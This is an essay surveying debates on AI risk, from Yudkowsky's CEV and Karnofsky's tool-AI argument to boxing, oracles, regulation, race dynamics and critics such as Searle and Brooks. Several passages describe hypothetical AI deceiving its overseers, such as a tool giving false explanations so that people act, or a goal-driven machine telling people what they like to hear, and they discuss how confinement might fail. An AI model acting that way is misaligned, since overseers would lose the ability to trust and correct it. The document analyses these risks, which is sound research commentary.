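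He had some reason to expect agreement, since much of what people argue about depends on facts, and knowing more would settle some of those disputes. He also suggested that hatreds tend to cancel because enemies hate each other, while goodwill like Gandhi's, which extended to everyone, adds up. This argument is attractive but incomplete, because two religions can conflict without hatred if each sincerely wants to save the whole world by incompatible means.

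The worst case Yudkowsky considered was that 80% of people might remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. A reader, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that nothing in the procedure ruled this out. Yudkowsky thought the discomfort came from a belief in inalienable rights. He replied that the machine could learn about such rights only from people, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

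Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard. A tolerant person would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Judging well would be hard, because an American of 1800 shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it. Even some abolitionists might have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky allowed the programmers about three attempts at defining what humanity wants, because he thought more would amount to trying until they got an answer they liked.

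He chose to combine everyone's wishes instead of granting each person's separately, because a collective procedure could later turn itself into an individual one, but not the reverse. This is a good argument for keeping options open, but it is weaker for Rovner's 20%, who might be outvoted at the first step and never get another chance.

CEV specifies a goal but almost nothing about how to compute it. Goertzel called it great science fiction and "incredibly infeasible", and suggested combining people's values as they are, which he named coherent aggregated volition. Yudkowsky accepted that the technical problem might be insoluble. He thought rough predictions about billions of people might be enough for what he called emergency first aid, and hoped the machine could make them without simulating anyone in enough detail to create a conscious person. Muehlhauser and Helm were more sympathetic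 to CEV than Goertzel was, and in their chapter they recommended further work on the philosophical theories it resembles, which define what is good by what people would want under ideal conditions.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* reprints a more basic objection from Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that any AGI set to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if its designers believed they had succeeded. Yudkowsky could cite the judge and the safe shutdown as safeguards, but they would also have to work the first time.

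### Build it first, then ask

Good's suggestion leaves the most to the machine. In a 1982 paper called "Ethical Machines", he imagined a machine that would read what people had written about ethics, find one or more consistent systems in it, and work out what followed from them. He expected an ultraintelligent machine to manage this and thought that was a reason not to fear such a machine.

This proposal assumes that a machine that can find a good ethical system will also adopt it, or at least report it honestly. Good's own condition from 1965, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it, has to be met before anyone asks the machine about ethics. The machine will already have some goal when it reads the moral philosophers. If that goal is to make paperclips, it will mainly learn from them what people like to hear.

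Yudkowsky had made a bolder version of this mistake. He recalled believing at sixteen that he only had to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way", and he did not admit the problem until he was twenty. Under CEV, programmers also ask a machine what is right, but they first have to define the question. Yudkowsky thought this was unavoidable, since nobody can find out what humanity wants without some working definition of wanting.

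### Written principles in 2026

AI companies now write down principles in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised OpenAI's principles around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need to use judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

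A short list of principles with firm limits resembles Asimov's laws but works more like Yudkowsky's Friendly AI of 2001. Treating an instruction as a signal of what somebody values is close to his external reference semantics. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter, as Yudkowsky wanted his machine to learn the reasons behind its programmers' judgements. Like Davis's proposal, the approach relies on a machine that already understands moral language.

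OpenAI's approach drops the ambition of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The company sets the boundaries itself and does not ask the model to work out what humanity would want after growing up further together. Yudkowsky would have objected to the programmers' privileged position, but a company that can revise its principles next year has less need to get them right for ever. The approach also gives up the hope of a proof. Yudkowsky could specify on paper whether his machine treated its goals as definitions or as guesses. OpenAI's staff can write that a model should serve what people value, but they have to infer from its behaviour whether training has taught it to do that or only to produce answers that score well.

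## Proposals to confine, delay or govern advanced AI

A company that can't tell whether training has given its model good goals can still limit what the model can do. People can also delay building such a machine, or ask governments to supervise everyone who might build one. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey covers remedies of each kind, along with designs for machines with safe goals. Limits, delays and laws are attractive because nobody has to write down what humanity values, though several of these remedies turn out to need a machine with good goals.

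### Boxes and oracles

Confining an AI means running it in a closed environment and controlling what passes between it and the rest of the world. A related idea is the oracle AI, the question-answering machine in Armstrong's paperclip argument. Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved harder than expected. They concluded that "even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges".

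Chalmers had pointed out that a perfectly sealed machine would be useless, because nobody could observe it. Designers therefore have to decide how much information to let through. Yampolskiy suggested asking only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without help. A researcher with two possible cures for cancer, for example, could ask which to test first. A wrong answer would only delay the researcher, who could still find the better treatment by testing both. But the rule excludes the questions for which people would most want a superintelligence, such as how to cure a disease when everyone else has failed.

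Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed checking an oracle's honesty by mixing in questions whose answers people already know, or by giving the same problem to several different machines and comparing the results. Others doubted that such limits would hold. Good warned in 1970 against relying on the power switch, and Vinge in 1993 called confinement "intrinsically impractical". *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints both passages.

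Sotala and Yampolskiy still wanted someone to develop cheap, easy-to-use confinement software, because a team that built an AGI unexpectedly would not have prepared for it, and the AGI might be weak enough for simple precautions to work. They also worried that such software would make careless teams feel they had done enough to be safe.

An oracle's owners have a strong motive to let it act. If a firm's oracle recommends 1,000 small decisions a day and an employee needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes 83 hours a day, which is the work of more than ten full-time employees. A rival that lets its machine carry out the decisions saves their wages and gets its results sooner. In share trading, where programs decide in a fraction of a second, people could not check each trade whatever the firm paid them.

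People may also stop checking a machine's advice while they are still officially in charge. Researchers feared that doctors who came to trust APACHE, an early program that advised them, would follow its recommendations automatically, and that its authority would become hard to challenge. An official who follows a machine's advice also has a ready excuse if things go wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore considered oracles a useful stepping stone and not a solution.

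### The argument about tools

GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. It did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong choice for donors, but people kept asking it to evaluate the Institute. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky gave his reasons on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded.

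Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, began with the plan to build a Friendly AI. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute proved its design safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving systems secure, and they still find proofs that were wrong or proved the wrong thing. Karnofsky thought complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

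He then proposed an alternative, which he called tool AI. Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting its first choice. Karnofsky compared the instructions for the two kinds of program:

agent: work out which action scores highest, then carry it out

tool: work out which action scores highest, then explain it to the user

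A tool and an agent perform the same calculation. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool and that people should expect AGI to do so too. A tool could also help researchers design a safe agent and test the design by experiment, which would make any earlier theory of Friendly AI unnecessary. He distinguished a tool, which would have no goal that confinement could frustrate, from the oracles in the Institute's writings, which were agents that people had either locked in a box or given the goal of answering helpfully.

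Some of the Institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that a team reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop such teams.

He also doubted the Institute's picture of the future, which he thought depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He argued that specialised programs might change the world so much before then that theories written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought the Institute would most likely make no difference, but that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would increase it.

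The rest of the essay was about the organisation. Karnofsky found few impressive endorsements, little effort to test its own abilities, and staff who seemed to think themselves unusually rational but had achieved little to prove it. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified a donation, and noted that the Institute's leading figures did too.

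### What Yudkowsky answered and the Institute conceded

Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the best design, but denied that it was a simple one. It took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. A machine that planned better than that would have to do original computer science, which is very different from searching a road map.

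Yudkowsky also thought explaining the plan was harder than it sounded. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence, so the designers have to specify what counts as a good explanation. If the tool chooses the explanation that leads to the best result by its own scoring, it may give people false information to get them to act. If it is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, it may choose a gloomy prediction that comes true because people believe it. The designers then face much the same problem as the designers of an agent, and he concluded that they would need the same specialists.

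This is a good objection to a tool that chooses its words for their effect. Karnofsky had in mind a plainer program that summarises its own calculation in a fixed way, as a map does. Whether that is possible depends on the calculation. A move by Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could be justified only with a tree of billions of positions. Karnofsky answered that engineers regularly build displays that make complicated programs understandable. Yudkowsky pointed to a program that combined 107 different methods to win a million-dollar prize for predicting which films Netflix customers would like. They did not settle the point, but the large neural networks that came later have been much harder to understand than Karnofsky hoped.

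Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions. Computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. Programmers design software to request human input when the input is worth the delay. He thought it unfair to blame the Institute for ignoring tool AI, since Good, Minsky and Vinge had not thought of it either, and Russell and Norvig's textbook did not mention it.

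His answer to the 90% estimate was less successful. Since he thought the complexity of human values was finite, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 experts would miss something. He added that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. But Karnofsky's complaint was that the Institute's plan allowed no wrong guesses.

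Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the criticism and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put tool AI in the second group. In the discussion below *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he said that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could eventually audit its accounts. Yudkowsky recalled that the board had reported the theft even though it expected donors to punish it for doing so.

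Muehlhauser argued that tools might not solve the problem, because even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had already accepted that this might happen, so their disagreement was about whether to prepare for it with a theory or with security measures.

The language models of about 2020 fitted Karnofsky's description of a tool fairly well. They only produced text, but they could do far more than most people had expected of a program that took no actions. Companies then connected them to web browsers and other software and let them work through long tasks alone, and by 2026 were selling most AI as agents. Karnofsky was right that very capable tools were possible, but he had also shown that they differ from agents only in the last instruction. Developers still use confinement as a precaution, often running agents in restricted environments and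 having a person approve certain actions.

### Giving up, or changing the order

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He suggested that people might have to give up some research on intelligent machines, nanotechnology and genetics. His proposal was milder than Butler's call to destroy every machine, but it came when companies could expect large profits from the research.

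Supporters of giving up technologies can cite some historical examples, such as China abandoning long sea voyages in the 15th century and Japan largely giving up firearms in the 17th. But both countries later took up what they had abandoned. The ban on biological weapons has lasted better, but no country gave up peaceful biology to achieve it. Sotala and Yampolskiy found no case of people permanently abandoning a technology with as many uses as AGI would have.

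Some writers thought hardware would be easier to restrict than ideas. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors, though he later decided this would not work. The essayist Gwern Branwen pointed out that progress in computing depends on a few expensive chip factories, which nobody could run in secret.

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. The aim is to change the order in which they arrive. If AGI were 20 years away and a reliable way to control it were 25 years away, delaying all research by ten years would only postpone the dangerous five-year gap between them. Developing the control method six years sooner would close the gap, even if nothing slowed AGI down.

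It is hard to know which research to speed up. Better computer networks might give a dangerous machine more computers to use, or might make those computers more secure. Some people wanted AGI research to wait until somebody had worked out the theory of safe goals. Others wanted it to go ahead while computers were still slow, so that progress would be gradual.

Other proposals would improve people first. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues suggested that a route to safe AI might begin with brain emulation, or copying a particular person's brain in software. The copy would start with motives people already knew something about. A team of copies running a hundred times faster than normal could do a century of safety research in a year, though everyone else would have to trust them with enormous power.

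Yudkowsky doubted that brain emulation would come before other kinds of advanced AI. He compared it to enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers, instead of learning how flight works and building a Boeing 747. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered an opposite comparison, in which someone who knows nothing about architecture builds a sturdy house by copying an existing one. Yudkowsky's comparison has fitted better so far, since nobody has emulated a human brain and engineers have built very capable AI without copying one.

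Goertzel proposed a "Nanny AI" that would forcibly delay the development of more advanced AI. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with a worldwide surveillance system and many robots. It would work to end disease and poverty and would prevent anyone from building dangerous technologies. After a fixed period, it would hand over control to a better machine that people had designed in the meantime.

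This would address Muehlhauser's worry about the seventh team, but only if the nanny were safe. It would have to tell dangerous research from harmless research, protect people without oppressing them, and give up power on time. Muehlhauser suspected that building it would be as hard as building a Friendly AI. A temporary ruler needs a less complete idea of the good life than a permanent one, but a mistake in its instructions could make its rule permanent.

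Nobody has built an AI nanny, and AI research has sped up since Joy wrote. The idea of controlling hardware has had more influence. In October 2022 the United States used the bottleneck Branwen had described when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it aimed to hold back a rival, not to make AI safer everywhere. Differential development continues in the safety teams at AI companies, but those companies also fund the research that the teams are trying to keep up with.

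### One machine for the United Nations

In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that there should sooner or later be only one "oracle" machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government.

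The joke depends on the large assumption that joining would serve the machines' goals. It might not if the two machines were built to defend rival countries. Eight years later Good mentioned another scheme, "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries. In the same paper he made the more practical suggestion of an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. The Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which began 30 and 35 years later, did much of what he had in mind.

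Others proposed ordinary regulation. Hibbard called for international rules to ensure that machines value people's long-term well-being, but gave little detail about how to enforce them. Posner suggested an American board that would review dangerous research and forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson outlined a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If so, governments would have to regulate the research and might have to suspend it.

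Hanson thought the law could protect people even from machines that did not share their values. If machines respected property rights, people could live on their savings, much as pensioners do now even though younger people could band together and take their money. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted this would last, because machines might have no reason to keep people around once people had hardly any power. They also thought people could not enforce the law against such machines without help from other machines that were already safe.

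Yudkowsky and colleagues expected a restrictive global treaty to be hard to enforce, because AI offered enormous benefits and a competitive advantage to whoever had it. Muehlhauser contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and heavy equipment that inspectors can track. He wrote that AI research needs "a few computers". Inspectors would also have to recognise a dangerous program when no one had seen one before.

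He was right about the second problem, but the first has become easier. Companies now train the most capable models in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A government could at least find out who can train such a model. That helps less with smaller models, or with models that anyone can download and run. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability.

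### Why careful teams might hurry

Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned of an arms race in which the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed" might win. This can happen even if every competitor would prefer to be careful.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are trying to build the first AGI. Winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no catastrophe. A laboratory that hurries always beats a careful one, but a machine built in a hurry has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only A hurries, it can expect

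0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60

and B can expect

0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 100 = −20

If both hurry, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. The full table is:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 60 |
| **A hurries** | A 60, B −20 | A 20, B 20 |

If laboratory B is careful, laboratory A gets 60 points by hurrying and 50 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 20 points by hurrying and loses 20 by being careful. Each laboratory therefore hurries, whatever it expects the other to do. They end up with 20 points each when they could have had 50, and everyone outside the two laboratories faces a 20% chance of catastrophe without having had a say.

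The result changes if the laboratories think hurrying is more dangerous. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, a laboratory that hurries against a careful rival can expect only 40 points, so it would rather be careful too. But if it thinks the rival is hurrying, it would still rather hurry, because it can expect 5 points instead of −30. The laboratories then need a reliable way to see what each other is doing more than they need a punishment for hurrying.

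If they stick to the 20% estimate, a fine can help. A fine of 15 points reduces the value of hurrying against a careful rival to 45, less than the 50 from being careful, so an agreement could hold. It does not stop two laboratories that already distrust each other, because against a rival that hurries, hurrying is still worth 5 points and being careful −20. Only a fine of more than 40 points makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does.

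Real laboratories don't agree on such numbers, and each may believe that it is the careful one. There may also be many laboratories in different countries, with no single regulator able to fine them all. Carl Shulman suggested that AI could inspect each country's research and report only treaty violations, so that governments would not have to reveal their other secrets. The governments would all have to trust the inspector, which again requires a machine with dependable goals.

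Goertzel expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everybody. He feared that negotiating a treaty would then take longer than finishing the AGI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was probably the closest event to an AGI Sputnik. The European Union has since adopted a binding law, the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but there is no global treaty of the kind Wilson outlined.

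In the United States, AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). In terms of the table, the accord imposes no fine. Auditors could still help companies that would be careful if they knew their rivals were, as long as the companies share the auditors' findings with one another.

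## Objections to the case as a whole

Some critics thought the whole case that advanced AI posed a danger was mistaken, and without a danger there would be no need for auditors or treaties. They argued that machines have no desires, that the worry came centuries too early, that it rested on too many guesses, or that it was a religion in disguise.

### Machines that want nothing

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the October 9, 2014 issue of *The New York Review of Books*. Searle was famous for his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for matching one set of Chinese symbols with another. The man's answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for symbols, understands nothing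 either.

His argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that sets out by itself to destroy us must have a real motive for doing so.
2. Only a conscious being can have a real motive.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So no computer will set out by itself to destroy us.

Searle granted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. But he thought the machines themselves have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess against Kasparov, since a player has to know that he is playing. Samuel had made a similar argument against Wiener in 1960, when he denied that machines have a will.

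Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what a machine does. Searle himself had written that nobody cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly an aeroplane or drive a car. By the same reasoning, a computer that crashes an aeroplane is just as dangerous if it isn't conscious.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives a real example of software causing harm without malice. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. MIRI also imagined a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that crushes people. The prisoner would want to know how good Deep Blue's moves were, and would hardly care whether it was "really" playing. Searle's review did not mention that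 Bostrom's definition of superintelligence took no position on consciousness.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a related objection on the website Edge, asking why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". MIRI agreed that the two are different, a point close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but replied that under his instrumental convergence thesis, a machine can be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone.

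Searle's first premise is therefore false if "sets out to destroy us" covers everything Bostrom was worried about. The argument could still offer some comfort if a machine had to be conscious to plan as well as people do, and MIRI admitted that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. However, engineers built today's language models without understanding consciousness. Searle's question matters more for how people should treat machines. If he was right, Bostrom's mind crime is impossible in an ordinary computer, and a future run entirely by computers would contain no conscious beings.

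### Too early to worry

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of its work. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, co-chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's published list has 25 members, including Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google's deep-learning team, and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars. The panel's instructions mentioned Good and Vinge, but the panel had no members from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute.

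The panel's members split into three groups, which dealt with loss of control, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. They talked by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met on February 21 and 22, 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the two situations were very different. The biologists had stopped some of their experiments and urgently needed rules, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

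Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on loss of control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it does not include that explanation, so it gives an outsider almost no way to judge whether they were right.

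The panel recommended much the same research that a person who fully accepted Good's argument could have asked for. Members wanted better ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do, and machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also suggested preparing for malicious software that would learn about its victims over a long period, although they knew of no such attack. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and study how likely each version of it was.

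About five years after the panel, Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, told an audience that a good fraction of AI researchers no longer thought, as they had in 2009, that the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. They had changed their minds mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear, so programmers could connect decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. Few had expected this progress to come from neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned. Selman said there was still no agreement on what to do, but he thought safeguards built into the systems were more promising than bans.

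In 2014, Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI that would report every five years for a century. In the memo setting out its topics, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he expected that delays in using AI, for example in hospitals, would continue to do more harm than the things people feared. He still included loss of control among the topics, because "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

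In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which Robohub reprinted in 2014, Rodney Brooks told people worried about AI to relax. Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, thought a malevolent machine would need intentions, skilful hands, and a deep understanding of the world and of people. A Roomba doesn't know that people or houses exist. Deep learning systems could pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. Brooks argued that more computing power alone would not fill these gaps. He drew a comparison with aeroplanes, which had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. He thought that with great luck the next thirty years might produce a machine with the intentions of a lizard, and concluded that nobody needed to worry for "the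 next few hundred years".

To support his view, Brooks cited Armstrong and Sotala's study of past forecasts, including its mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. He took the study to show that everyone was guessing. Sotala found it curious that Brooks then made a very confident guess of his own. If nobody knows when something will happen, it may happen soon as well as late.

Russell replied with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a leading expert's confidence is not enough to justify waiting, though it can't show how often experts are wrong in this way.

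Brooks was badly wrong about understanding. Twelve years later, a language model can explain at length why a cat resembles a dog more than a salamander. He has been more accurate about robots. In November 2026, Robohub reported that the latest study in Horvitz's series lists AI with a physical body among the field's grand challenges.

A more modest and more convincing version of the objection is that, even if advanced AI was only decades away in 2009, people could not easily prepare for it without knowing what it would look like. Karnofsky made this point about the Singularity Institute's theories in 2012, and the sudden success of neural networks supports it. But the objection applies mainly to detailed designs for a safe machine. The panel's advice to find ways of checking what complex systems will do was useful whichever kind of machine arrived.

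### Multiplying the steps

The Singularity Institute had helped fund Ben Goertzel's project to build a general AI, and for a time he held the title of its director of research. When he wrote about the project in 2010, readers influenced by the institute told him he might kill everybody. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for this claim anywhere, so he put one together himself:

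| Premise, as Goertzel stated it | His opinion |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
| Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon go wrong | Doubtful, since values have kept changing and seem fairly robust |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a sudden jump in its intelligence is fairly likely | Possible, but only after a gradual and obvious approach to human ability |
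| Such a jump would probably end badly unless the design was provably safe | Unknown until people can experiment with early AGI |

Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case. He objected that people had shown this to be possible and then talked as if they had shown it to be likely.

He gave no probabilities, but the complaint is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen: people build AGI, it becomes far more capable than they are, its goals conflict with theirs, nobody corrects it in time, and the damage is permanent. If the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is

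0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So a person who finds every step likely should still think the catastrophe unlikely. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is only about 3%.

The calculation is correct, but the steps are probably not independent. For example, they may all depend on how easy it is to improve a machine's intelligence. Suppose there is an even chance that it is easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is now

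0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.30

That is 30% instead of 3%. But if more capable machines are also easier to teach human values, as Hibbard thought, the second step makes the third less likely, and simple multiplication exaggerates the danger.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen avoided the problem by asking how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (Nielsen, 2011) used three steps: human-level AI within a hundred years, rapid self-improvement, and a complete transformation of the world. He thought a reasonable person could put the first two anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the third from 20% to 90%. Multiplying these gives a probability of between 0.2% and just over 70% that all three happen. With figures he considered moderate, the range was about 1% to 50%.

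Nielsen ruled out more extreme figures because nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify them. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were completely certain how to spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. But his lower limit depends heavily on the number of steps, and would be one in a million with six steps at 10% each instead of three. His last step was also that the world would be transformed, possibly for the better, so the chance of a catastrophe would be lower than his figures.

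Dividing an ordinary event into enough steps can make it look unlikely. A commuter's journey to work might involve 20 steps, from waking up to finding the office open. If she gives each a 95% chance, she should expect to arrive only 36% of the time. She actually arrives nearly every day, so her estimates for the steps must be too low. Nobody can check the estimates for AI in this way, because the events they describe have not happened before. The five steps also describe only one route to disaster. Machines might replace people through competition without any sudden jump in ability, and the chance of that has to be added.

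A 3% chance could also be far too high to ignore. With 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance that everyone dies amounts to 240 million deaths on average. A 3% chance is also much larger than the one-in-a-billion chances that can make expected-value arguments absurd.

Goertzel answered this too, arguing that people are dying now of diseases that AGI might cure. He joked that anyone who held it back for speculative reasons was "killing my grandma". About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent all of those deaths, a four-year delay would mean 240 million deaths, the same as the expected toll of the 3% risk of extinction. The comparison strongly favors AGI and leaves out all the people who would never be born after an extinction, but it does show that caution can also lead to deaths.

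Goertzel's objection succeeds against the people who told him he was almost certain to kill everyone. It is much weaker against the claim that the risk deserves serious research, which he accepted. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction.

### Religion and distraction

In *Singular Simplicity*, an article in an engineering magazine, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes his main evidence. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, thought he had seen less technological progress than his parents had, and less still than his grandparents. Computers had improved very quickly, but most other things had not.

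This is a reasonable point against Kurzweil's forecasts. It hardly affects Good's intelligence explosion, which could follow a century of slow progress.

The cosmologist Martin Rees also had doubts about the singularity that Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, but he still warned about the dangers of new technology in his book *Our Final Hour*. He later helped to found a centre at Cambridge to study existential risks.

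Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, made the comparison with religion most fully. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he argued that technical people who reject traditional religion had rebuilt it around computers, expecting an end of days after which a being with supreme power would run the world. He thought the people who longed for this being and the people who dreaded it believed the same myth.

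Lanier also thought the myth harmed translators. Automatic translation works by matching new sentences with examples from millions of human translators, and companies have to keep collecting new examples because language changes. If the public thinks of the program as an independent mind, nobody asks why the translators go unpaid. Lanier compared this to priests telling labourers that a pyramid is for the god when it serves the priests.

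The resemblance to religion is a good reason to look for wishful thinking, especially in writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil, who looked forward to the event. It does not show that the danger is imaginary. People have predicted the end of the world for bad reasons many times, but nuclear weapons can still destroy cities. Lanier's point about translators has become more important since 2014, because companies now train language models on the work of nearly everyone who has published anything online.

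Lanier illustrated his argument about distraction with an imaginary cheap drone that anyone could print and send out to kill. He thought it did not matter whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent the drones, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He concluded that people should control dangerous devices and stop arguing about autonomous algorithms.

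This is sensible advice about drones, and it would help against both careless people and dangerous machines. But Lanier's example gives the teenagers and the AI the same weapon and the same skill, while Bostrom was worried about a machine that plans far better than its opponents. A government can't list every dangerous device if its opponent is better at inventing them. If the police seized the printers, such a machine might design a different weapon or persuade somebody to build one.

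### Who took part

Most AI researchers published nothing on this subject before 2015. Those who did often wrote on blogs. In *Is AI scary?*, Dechter (2013) said he was "not remotely worried", having spent many months struggling to build an artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Singularity Is Far* why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the subject. Goertzel and Nielsen wrote on their own blogs, and Brooks wrote on his company's. Of the eighteen people who replied to Lanier on Edge, only Brooks and Russell had made their careers in AI research.

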